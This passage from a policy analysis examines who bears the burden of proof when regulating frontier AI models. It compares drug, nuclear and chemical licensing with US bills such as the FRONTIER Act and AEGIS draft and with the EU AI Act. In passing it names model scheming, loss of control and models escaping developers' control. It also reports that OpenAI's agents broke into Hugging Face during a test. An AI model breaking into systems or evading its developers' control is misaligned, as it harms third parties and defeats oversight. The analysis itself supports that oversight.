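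A licence to train would close this gap, but the developer would have to prove something about a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer's best evidence would come from smaller models, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably. The paper suggested licensing the deployment of frontier models and "potentially the development", but also warned against overregulation.

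A legislature could require different proof at each stage. American reactor builders have traditionally needed one permit to build a plant and a separate licence to run it. An AI developer might similarly have to prove before training that its security would keep thieves from copying the weights, and before release that its safeguards would withstand attackers. Both claims are easier to prove than an estimate of the yearly risk of catastrophe, and the regulator would learn something about the developer before release, the riskier stage.

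A narrower trigger is the use of one model to build the next. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed this in an outline for legislation in November 2026. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. A waiting period gives people time to find problems, but a developer can wait it out without proving anything. Amodei's outline also includes a power to block training or use when a model's capabilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not improved to match. Legislators would have to decide who must prove that the safeguards have or haven't kept up.

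Developers also change their models after release, by retraining them or giving them new tools. If every change needs a new licence, the regulator will get more applications than it can review, but if none does, a developer could license a weak model and then strengthen it. American drug law sorts manufacturing changes by how much they might matter. A company must wait for approval before a major change, can go ahead with many moderate ones after 30 days if the regulator does not object, and reports minor ones once a year. This system is harder to copy for AI, because nobody can be sure in advance which changes to a model are minor.

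### When the regulator does not answer

In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than a hundred people in the United States. Congress then passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to file evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But the government still had to act to keep a drug off the market, because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the government refused it or extended its review, to 180 days at most.

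The thalidomide case showed how much this system depended on a reviewer's persistence. The drug's American distributor applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960. The drug could have gone on sale if Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, had let the 60 days run out. She was not satisfied with the evidence, so she prevented this by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete. She was still withholding approval when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects.

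In 1962 Congress reversed the default. The FDA now has 180 days to approve a drug or offer the company a hearing, and if it misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market. The company can ask a court to order a decision, but such an order doesn't require approval. For clinical trials, a company may still start testing a drug on people 30 days after filing its plans unless the FDA objects. This difference seems sensible because a trial exposes far fewer people to the drug than general sale does.

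REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation of 2006, also uses both defaults. A company that registers an ordinary substance may start making it after three weeks unless the European Chemicals Agency finds the file incomplete. If the substance is on a list of very hazardous ones, the company needs explicit authorisation after a set date.

Some recent AI proposals resemble the 1938 law. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026. Under the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model before release and could take another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government did not finish in time. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law has a similar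 default, and its evaluator could not block a release at all. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint's most important requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. A short deadline is particularly risky when the reviewer still has to develop the tests.

Deadlines can influence a regulator's decisions even when missing one does not lead to automatic approval. Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and worked to target dates for its reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn's *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a hurried reviewer might plausibly resolve doubts in the applicant's favour.

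A developer still needs some protection from a regulator that never answers. A statute could allow a developer that gets no answer to run only a small trial on its own servers, or let it ask a court to set a deadline for the decision. Neither option would allow the release of a model that the regulator had not finished reviewing.

### Who has to persuade at the hearing

Existing licensing laws usually put the persuasive burden on the applicant. Under the FDA's rule for formal hearings, 21 CFR 12.87, whoever contends that a drug is safe and asks for its approval has the burden of proving that it is safe. By statute, the FDA must refuse a drug, even without finding it dangerous, if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe" or if the agency has too little information to tell.

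The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 2.325, places the burden of proof on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer rules otherwise. A company that wants a licence therefore has to persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on the "reasonable assurance" standard described earlier. If the Commission's staff want an order against a plant already running, the staff bear the burden. A drafter who copied this rule for AI would put the burden on developers at licensing and on the regulator afterwards, perhaps without meaning to.

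An applicant with a persuasive burden loses if the evidence is inconclusive, as a European case shows. Under REACH, a company that cannot show that it has adequately controlled the risk from a listed substance must show that the benefits outweigh the risk and that there are no suitable alternatives. In 2016 the European Commission authorised the sale of two lead pigments for certain paints. Sweden challenged the decision because it thought safer alternatives existed, and the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in 2019. The court held that if it is still uncertain whether suitable alternatives exist after everyone has submitted evidence, the applicant has not met its burden and the Commission may not authorise the use. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2021.

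The General Court also held that the Commission could not make up for gaps in the proof by attaching conditions to the authorisation. An AI regulator would often be tempted to do this, for instance by approving a doubtful model on condition that the developer monitors it closely. Monitoring is part of the proof if it keeps the risk below the limit, but if it only checks whether the risk is below the limit, the developer hasn't proved its case yet. A legislature that wants to allow releases before that proof is complete should create a separate provisional licence.

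### Objectors and decision-makers

A law can give the applicant the persuasive burden and still require something of the applicant's critics. Anyone who wants a hearing on a nuclear licence has to show a stake in the outcome, identify a specific dispute with the application, and support it with facts or expert opinion. Because of these requirements, the citizens' groups at Oyster Creek got a hearing on only one of seven challenges. A similar rule for AI would address the complaint that developers might have to disprove every imaginable disaster. But it could also shut out good objections if critics cannot see the safety case or test the model.

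Challenging an approval in court is harder. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a group of doctors could not sue to reverse the FDA's decisions to relax the rules on an abortion drug, because the decisions had not injured them. A critic of a frontier model may have the same difficulty, since a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe for everyone is not an obvious injury to anyone in particular. A developer whose application fails, however, can easily show an injury. American courts would therefore hear challenges to wrongful refusals much more often than to wrongful approvals, which gives the regulator a legal reason, though not necessarily a political one, to approve doubtful models. Congress could partly correct this by funding an office to oppose applications inside the agency, where the constitutional limits on lawsuits do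 not apply.

The burden also depends on who decides. The NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks, but outsiders would find it hard to check its reasons. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that any AI company worth $1 billion or more should need Congress's approval to operate. A new authority would deal with smaller companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A vote in Congress is an odd way to apply a burden of proof, because legislators do not have to find facts or explain how sure they are. It makes more sense as a decision about which companies the public is willing to trust with the technology.

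### Taking a licence away

Once a developer has its licence, anyone who wants to stop the model is asking to change the status quo. American pesticide law splits the burden of proof in the equivalent situation. Under 40 CFR 164.80, whoever wants to cancel a pesticide's registration must first present a case for doing so, but the company defending the registration keeps the ultimate burden of persuasion. If the evidence is evenly balanced after the hearing, the company loses its registration.

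This split would suit AI quite well. An outside laboratory that finds a new way around a model's safeguards can produce evidence of the flaw, but may be unable to show how much it adds to the yearly risk. The developer is better placed to answer that question, and the pesticide rule would require it to do so. The legislature should write the split into the statute, because section 7(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act generally puts the burden of persuasion on the party seeking an order, and only another statute can override it.

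Withdrawing an approval can take years even when the burden of proof favours the regulator. In October 2000 the FDA proposed to end its approval of Baytril, an antibiotic made by Bayer, for use in poultry, because the treatment was producing resistant bacteria that could infect people. The agency first had to produce evidence that raised serious questions about the drug's safety, and Bayer then had to prove that it was safe. Bayer failed to do so, but the approval lasted until September 2005, and in that time an AI developer could release and retire several frontier models.

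American drug and pesticide law both allow emergency suspension when a product is an imminent hazard. The health secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug. For dangers that are serious but not imminent, conditions in the licence may work better. The Environmental Protection Agency registered flubendiamide, an insecticide, on condition that the makers would withdraw it if the agency found it too harmful, and cancelled the registrations in 2016. A hearing on this kind of cancellation deals mainly with whether the company met the condition, and the law requires a decision within 75 days of the request for a hearing. An AI licence could similarly lapse if a named test showed that a model had a dangerous ability.

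An expiry date is meant to make the developer apply again and persuade the agency again. Jayapal's charters would last ten years, which is far too long to check any one model. Even a one-year licence might not end after a year, because the Administrative Procedure Act keeps an existing licence for a continuing activity in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application. The nuclear rules contain a similar provision. The licence for the second reactor at Indian Point, near New York City, was due to expire in September 2013, but the reactor ran for five more years before the Commission decided on the renewal. A statute would have to override this rule to make AI licences expire on time.

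### How the positions change in court

A developer that is refused a license can usually sue, but it must then show that the refusal was unlawful, not just that its model is probably safe. When an American court reviews a decision made after a formal hearing, it asks whether "substantial evidence" supports the agency's findings, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. The court can therefore uphold a refusal that it would not have made itself.

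Suppose a statute requires 95% confidence that a model is within the limit. After reading the same evidence, one reasonable reviewer is 90% confident and another is 97% confident. A deferential court would uphold the first reviewer's refusal if the developer challenged it, and the second reviewer's approval if critics challenged it. How strict the developer's burden is therefore depends on the official who applies it.

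*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) shows how hard it can be to overturn a refusal. Two companies wanted to sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids, and the law required them to show that this would be "appropriate for the protection of public health". The FDA refused, mainly because they had no strong evidence that the flavours helped adult smokers enough to outweigh the risk to young people. The companies argued that the agency had misled them about what evidence it wanted, and a federal appeals court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside, finding that the FDA had not departed improperly from its earlier guidance, but it sent one question back to the lower court.

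AI developers would probably have the same complaint, because a new regulator would be working out its evidence requirements while deciding its first cases. The ruling suggests that American courts would tolerate much of this. In an earlier case about nuclear waste, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court had said that judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

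Courts defer to regulators much less on what a statute means than on evidence. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), American judges have had to reach their own view of an ambiguous statute instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. If Congress required only that a model pose no "unreasonable risk", a court might decide for itself what that means, unless Congress had clearly left the decision to the regulator. If the statute set a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, the argument would mostly be about evidence, so a precise requirement protects the regulator as well as the developer.

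If a developer wins a court challenge to a licence refusal, the court normally sends the case back to the agency rather than granting the licence, and the model stays unreleased in the meantime. A legislature could instead let developers appeal to a specialist tribunal that decides the facts afresh. The legislature would then need to specify who has to persuade the tribunal. Otherwise, an applicant that failed to persuade the regulator that its model was safe might win on appeal because the regulator could not prove to the tribunal that the model was unsafe.

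### Which AI proposals demand proof

Support for licensing has changed considerably over time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models. The licence would depend on having programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. A company could have all four without knowing whether its model was safe, so the burden on developers would be closer to showing reasonable care than to showing that risk is below a set limit.

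The same two senators introduced a different kind of bill in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for dangers such as loss of control and scheming. The text on Congress.wiki bars developers from deploying models unless they take part and hand over the required information, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Because the bill requires only access, a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the department found the results alarming.

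The department would also have to recommend a permanent system, possibly including licences, within 360 days, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence.)

Access to models seems easier to get. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a U.S. government testing body, evaluate their models before release. The center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. Making access compulsory is more contentious. In September 2026 opponents blocked a Senate bill that would have given the government 45 days with each model before release.

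Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November 2026. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argues that companies ought to be able to "show they've done their homework" before a model is widely used. The announcement describes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but it does not mention an approval that a developer must win before release. Although Maloy's wording suggests a burden of proof, the outline appears to require evidence from developers while leaving the government to act if it wants to stop a model.

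ARI's blueprint is harder to classify. The government would set minimum standards and decide whether each developer's framework meets them, but no developer would need a licence before release. In an emergency, officials could order a model stopped for 72 hours, but would then have to go to court with substantial evidence of severe harm. Yet ARI also proposes that when someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. Doubt would then count against the developer, much as it does under a licence. ARI doesn't specify who could start a dispute or how much evidence they would need. The clause would be stricter than most licensing laws if any critic could start one by sending a letter, but fairly mild if only a government examiner could do so, after finding a fault.

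Jayapal's proposal is the clearest demand for proof. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government testing facilities and receive federal approval before release. The proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company".

| Proposal | What the developer must do before release | If the reviewer is left in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023 | Hold a licence that depends on safety programmes | Not specified |
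| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Join the testing programme and hand over information | Release goes ahead |
| American AI Security Act | Give the NSA access and generally carry out its recommendations | Release goes ahead unless the NSA recommends otherwise |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Follow a safety framework and accept outside checks | Release apparently goes ahead, subject to emergency powers |
| ARI | Meet federal minimum standards | Work stops if there is a dispute about a safeguard |
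| Jayapal | Demonstrate safety and win approval | No release |

Congress had not enacted any of these by the start of December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what form the new majority's work on AI will take.

### Whether drug approval is the right model

In June 2026 Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and argued that the models should have to go through technical testing, as aircraft do. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell had already examined the comparison with drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as requiring a minimum amount of experiment and making a licence depend at least partly on the results. They give four reasons for doubting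 that a simple version would work for frontier AI.

- It is hard to define the product. A pill has a fixed formula, whereas a model keeps changing and behaves differently when someone connects it to new tools.
- Nobody knows the full range of harms, let alone their probabilities.
- Harm can spread. A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, while a model that helps to start an epidemic injures people who have never used it.
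- Several companies may share responsibility for a system, for example one that trains the model and another that adapts and sells it.

Uncertainty about the harms seems the most serious of these for a burden of proof. A drug trial can estimate how often patients get hurt because each patient is a fairly separate test of the same drug. As explained earlier, we can learn little about attackers from clean tests of an AI model. The spread of harm, however, is partly a reason for a stricter licence, since it makes a wrongful release more damaging.

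Supporters of licensing could reply that drug testing was also much cruder when Congress first required it. After 1962 companies needed "adequate and well-controlled investigations" to show that their drugs worked, and this requirement helped make controlled trials routine. AI developers might produce better evidence too once they could not sell anything without it. But even in 1938 a chemist could have fed Elixir Sulfanilamide to rats and learned that it was poisonous, and there may be no equally simple test for whether a model is scheming. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out licensing. They expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could ease some of these difficulties, which strengthens the earlier case for collecting evidence first.

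### The suspension of June 2026

The United States has already stopped access to frontier models without a licensing law. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to their models. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later, Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of restrictions under export-control law. Reuters, in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, describes the two as the company's most advanced models. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

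This was in effect licensing, since the models stayed unavailable until officials allowed them back. But Anthropic had no published standard to meet. ARI complained in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer in that position cannot tell which risk worries the officials, how sure they need to be, or whether more tests would help.

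Export law also lacks most of the protections described above. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on hearings and court review. As a result, section 7(c) does not allocate the burden of proof, and a company cannot bring the usual claim that a decision was arbitrary. The company could still argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but the suspension might well end before a court ruled.

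A power like this has some merit, because it works quickly and officials may know about a threat that they cannot discuss in public. Less than three weeks is also a short delay if the danger was real. But without a standard, outsiders cannot judge whether the suspension was justified, or whether Anthropic got its models back by producing good evidence or by negotiating well. Other developers also have little idea what they should do differently. A licensing statute could allow a short emergency suspension but require the government to state within days what the developer has to prove.

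## Placing the burden in enforcement: stop orders, fines and prosecutions

Most activities are lawful until an authority acts against them. Under this default, a developer can train and release a frontier model without asking anyone, and a regulator who objects must start a case and usually prove it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays in use. Delay benefits the developer, unlike under licensing. If officials need ninety days to prepare a case, the developer can keep selling the model in the meantime while the public is exposed to the risk.

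A legislature can weaken this default without requiring licences. It can let the regulator act on weak evidence, presume some facts against the developer, or make an accused person prove a defence. How much of this is fair depends on the sanction. Officials can lift a stop order that turns out to be mistaken. A fine punishes a company for something it has already done, and a prosecution can put someone in prison.

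### Stopping a model under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal for stopping models is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

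The definition of an imminent catastrophic risk covers much more than disasters that are days away. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

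Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now or soon, but the catastrophe itself could be years away. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, because otherwise the word adds almost nothing. The drafters should settle which reading applies, since the choice could matter more than who bears the burden. It is fairly easy to argue that the best current models already present a material risk of serious cyberattacks, but very hard to show that a particular attack is about to happen.

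An order would go through four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time for that.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or a week after the ruling if that is sooner. To keep the model stopped, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with written findings and reasons.
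4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as new findings justify it.

The developer benefits if it asks for a hearing and the Secretary never rules, because the Secretary cannot issue a final order before ruling and cannot replace an expired provisional order with another based on the same facts.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence supports the order", which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes as the burden of justifying the order. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary has chosen, also runs the hearing, and the Secretary makes the final ruling on whether that burden has been met.

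Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order had followed it. The federal district court in Washington could then set the final order aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. A developer whose model earns $10 million a day could therefore lose $450 million in sales over 45 days before a judge assessed the evidence.

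### What "adequate evidence" might mean

The bill does not define "adequate evidence", but the phrase has a history in federal contracting. An agency can suspend a company from new contracts on adequate evidence of wrongdoing, which means enough information to support a reasonable belief. To exclude the company for longer, the agency generally needs a preponderance of the evidence. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington compared adequate evidence to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. The same court would hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act, so it might well make the same comparison.

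If it did, a Secretary who was only 50% confident, or perhaps even 30% confident, that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk could stop it. The government would have the burden of persuasion, but doubt would count against the developer while the order lasted. A developer would presumably argue for the ordinary civil standard, citing *Greenwich Collieries*. But section 7(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act covers formal hearings, and the bill doesn't clearly call for one.

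The earlier formula can justify a standard this low. If leaving a dangerous model in use is nine times as bad as stopping a safe one, a regulator should stop a model once she is more than 10% confident that it is dangerous.

A lower standard of proof for short stop orders makes sense if much of the danger falls in the next few weeks, or if those weeks will bring better evidence. Shortness alone doesn't justify it, because a shorter order does less harm to the developer but also prevents less harm. If the danger is spread evenly over the year, halving an order's length halves both the harm it prevents and the harm it does, so the threshold stays the same.

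By that reasoning, the government should need stronger proof as time passes, but the bill does not require this. Each renewal requires a new finding, but the clause on the burden of proof applies only to the hearing on the provisional order. A model could therefore stay suspended for a year without the standard rising.

It is also unclear who bears the burden of proof when a developer asks the Secretary to lift an order, because the bill doesn't allocate it at this stage. The Secretary must lift the order if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk, and has 14 days to answer an application. The developer would probably have to show that the danger had passed, since it is asking for the change.

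The Secretary could reduce this uncertainty by publishing methods for assessing models, because a final order would then have to include a technical assessment that applied them. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any, and a Secretary who wanted more discretion would have a reason not to. The Secretary could also restrict only certain users or uses. An order that kept a model from anonymous customers but not from hospitals would do much less harm than a full suspension, which would justify acting on weaker evidence.

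### Safeguards that are inadequate but not an emergency

Section 5 would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced the risks enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh them. If it decided that a model failed this test so badly that the risk was imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The referral would probably be the government's best evidence, but it would not stop the model by itself.

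If the verifier finds the safeguards inadequate but sees no imminent danger, the developer need only describe, within 14 days, what it has done or intends to do about the verifier's recommendations. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. A developer that denies access or fails to file its reports faces fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, but the bill contains no express fine for leaving the safeguards inadequate. Unless the Commerce Department closed this gap by regulation, a developer could keep its model on the market after truthfully answering that it intended to do very little.

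This is the main weakness the bill's supporters have raised. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies fix known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". One such power would be to fine a developer that failed to follow a verifier's recommendation, unless the developer proved that another measure worked at least as well. The developer would then bear a persuasive burden on a narrow question it could often answer.

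The bill reverses the burden for verifiers. If a model that a verifier has approved turns out not to meet the test, the verifier loses its licence unless it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to carry out the fix was to blame. This gives verifiers a good reason to record what they find. It may also tempt them to recommend every fix they can think of, so that they can keep their licences whatever goes wrong.

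### Asking a judge first

Anthropic has been offering members of Congress its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, which sets a similar threshold but has a different decision-maker. CNA reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The department would need to point to a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

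The government bears the burden under both proposals, but a judge who was unsure would rule differently under each. Under the AEGIS draft, the department would have failed to persuade her to the ordinary civil standard, so the developer could continue with the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, she would probably leave the order in place, because a decision can be reasonable without being clearly right. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and it does seem weaker on this point at least.

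Judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours and, in an emergency, without hearing the other side, so their lack of technical expertise is a stronger argument against using them than delay. A judge with no technical staff may have to choose between government witnesses who rely on secret intelligence and company witnesses who know the model far better than she does. If she is still in doubt, she has to let the model continue. But her independence has some value, particularly to a company that has quarrelled with the administration, as Anthropic has.

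The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deemed capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. After receiving a report and consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day.

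Tying orders to incidents makes the government's case easier to prove, because an official can investigate what has happened instead of predicting what might. But the government can't issue an order until something has gone wrong. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It therefore might not have covered the attack its sponsors cited, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model.

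| Proposal | Who decides first | What the government must show | If a judge is left unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | Order probably stands |
| AEGIS draft | Federal judge | A foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed kind | Model continues, at the ordinary civil standard |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Apparently a reported incident and a capacity for catastrophic harm | Order probably stands, if courts apply their usual deference |

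### Limits on officials and on states

One argument for a statute of this kind is that the present arrangements work badly. Commenting on the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, the Institute for Law & AI objected that existing powers are legally questionable, were not designed for frontier AI, and give the affected company no due process. Anthropic's suspension that month is a fair example. Section 8 would become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as fear of foreign espionage, could perhaps still rely on export law.

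In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road". The duties to publish and report are fairly clear, but Section 8 is unclear as long as developers have to guess what counts as "material", "imminent" and "adequate".

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The audit clause also covers approvals that a state might require before release. A state therefore probably could not require developers to persuade its own regulator before releasing a model. The bill puts the burden of proof on the government and would prevent states from shifting it to developers.

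That could change under a revised bill that Trahan outlined in November, which would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that the bill would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build new models, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. None of the reported changes affects the burden of proof in section 8. But if state laws could be stricter than federal law, a state could try a reverse burden while Congress kept the ordinary one.

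### Fines for breaking a state law

To fine a company, the government usually has to prove that the company broke a rule, which is easier than proving that a model is dangerous. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Under California's Evidence Code, whoever makes a claim must prove it by a preponderance of the evidence, unless another law sets a different standard. SB 53 doesn't set one, so the developer wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

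New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar plan, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban. Trahan's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws. In Illinois, too, the party suing must by default prove its case, so a developer would win if the evidence were evenly balanced, unless the statute provided otherwise.

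These laws require developers to produce evidence that the state can then use against them. Often, though, the evidence can only show that a developer broke its own promises, and those promises may have been weak.

Shifting the burden of proof would make little difference when the maximum fine is $1 million. Suppose a developer could save $20 million by skipping a test it promised in its framework, and the Attorney General had a 30% chance of proving the breach. The expected fine would be at most $300,000. If the developer instead had to prove its innocence and was certain to fail, it would pay at most $1 million, so skipping the test would still be profitable, reputation aside. SB 1047, by contrast, would have allowed a first penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training.

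### Asking developers for proof of reasonable steps

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a stronger duty. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a September Reuters report that developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care and have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. How much power the government should have was still under discussion.

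The negotiators have reportedly considered letting the Commerce Department request proof that a developer took reasonable steps. Although "proof" suggests a persuasive burden, the developer would seem to bear an evidential burden at most, unless the statute made failure to satisfy the department a violation in itself. Without such a clause, the department would still have to prove in court that the steps were unreasonable, even if the developer had sent extensive evidence and left it unconvinced. If the developer could be fined only for failing to reply, it would have just a reporting duty.

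American advertising law gives the regulator a way to enforce an evidential burden. In a 1972 case about Pfizer's claims for a sunburn treatment, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted the rule that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC still has to prove that the company had no such basis, but it doesn't have to prove that the claim was false. A company that had no evidence when it made the claim will usually lose, even if it runs tests after the FTC contacts it.

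A similar rule for AI would prohibit developers from releasing a frontier model unless they already held evidence from which a competent expert could conclude that the main safeguards work. The regulator would keep the persuasive burden, but it would have to prove what the developer knew on the day of release, which documents can show, instead of how dangerous the model is. A developer that had tested honestly but reached the wrong conclusion would not be fined. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the fine is meant to encourage testing or to make developers pay for their mistakes.

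### Europe's presumption about large models

The European Union's AI Act reverses the burden only on whether a model is powerful enough to need special rules. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a model with such capabilities counts as posing a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

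Article 52 lets the developer present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, because of its specific characteristics, its model exceptionally does not pose a systemic risk. If the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated and the developer has not shown this, the Commission must reject them. The presumption of systemic risk, unlike the presumption in *Burdine*, does not disappear once the developer produces evidence. If the Commission is undecided, the classification stands, so the developer bears a persuasive burden.

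The default outcome is mild, however, because the model stays on the market while its developer must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A crude measure such as computing power is tolerable here, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold faces extra work rather than a ban. The same presumption would be much harder to justify if it led straight to a stop order.

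Developers can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties, but signing it isn't conclusive proof that they do. A developer that neither follows the code nor meets an official European standard has to demonstrate that it complies in some other adequate way. Meeting an official standard will count for more than following the code, because it will create a presumption that the developer complies with the duties the standard covers.

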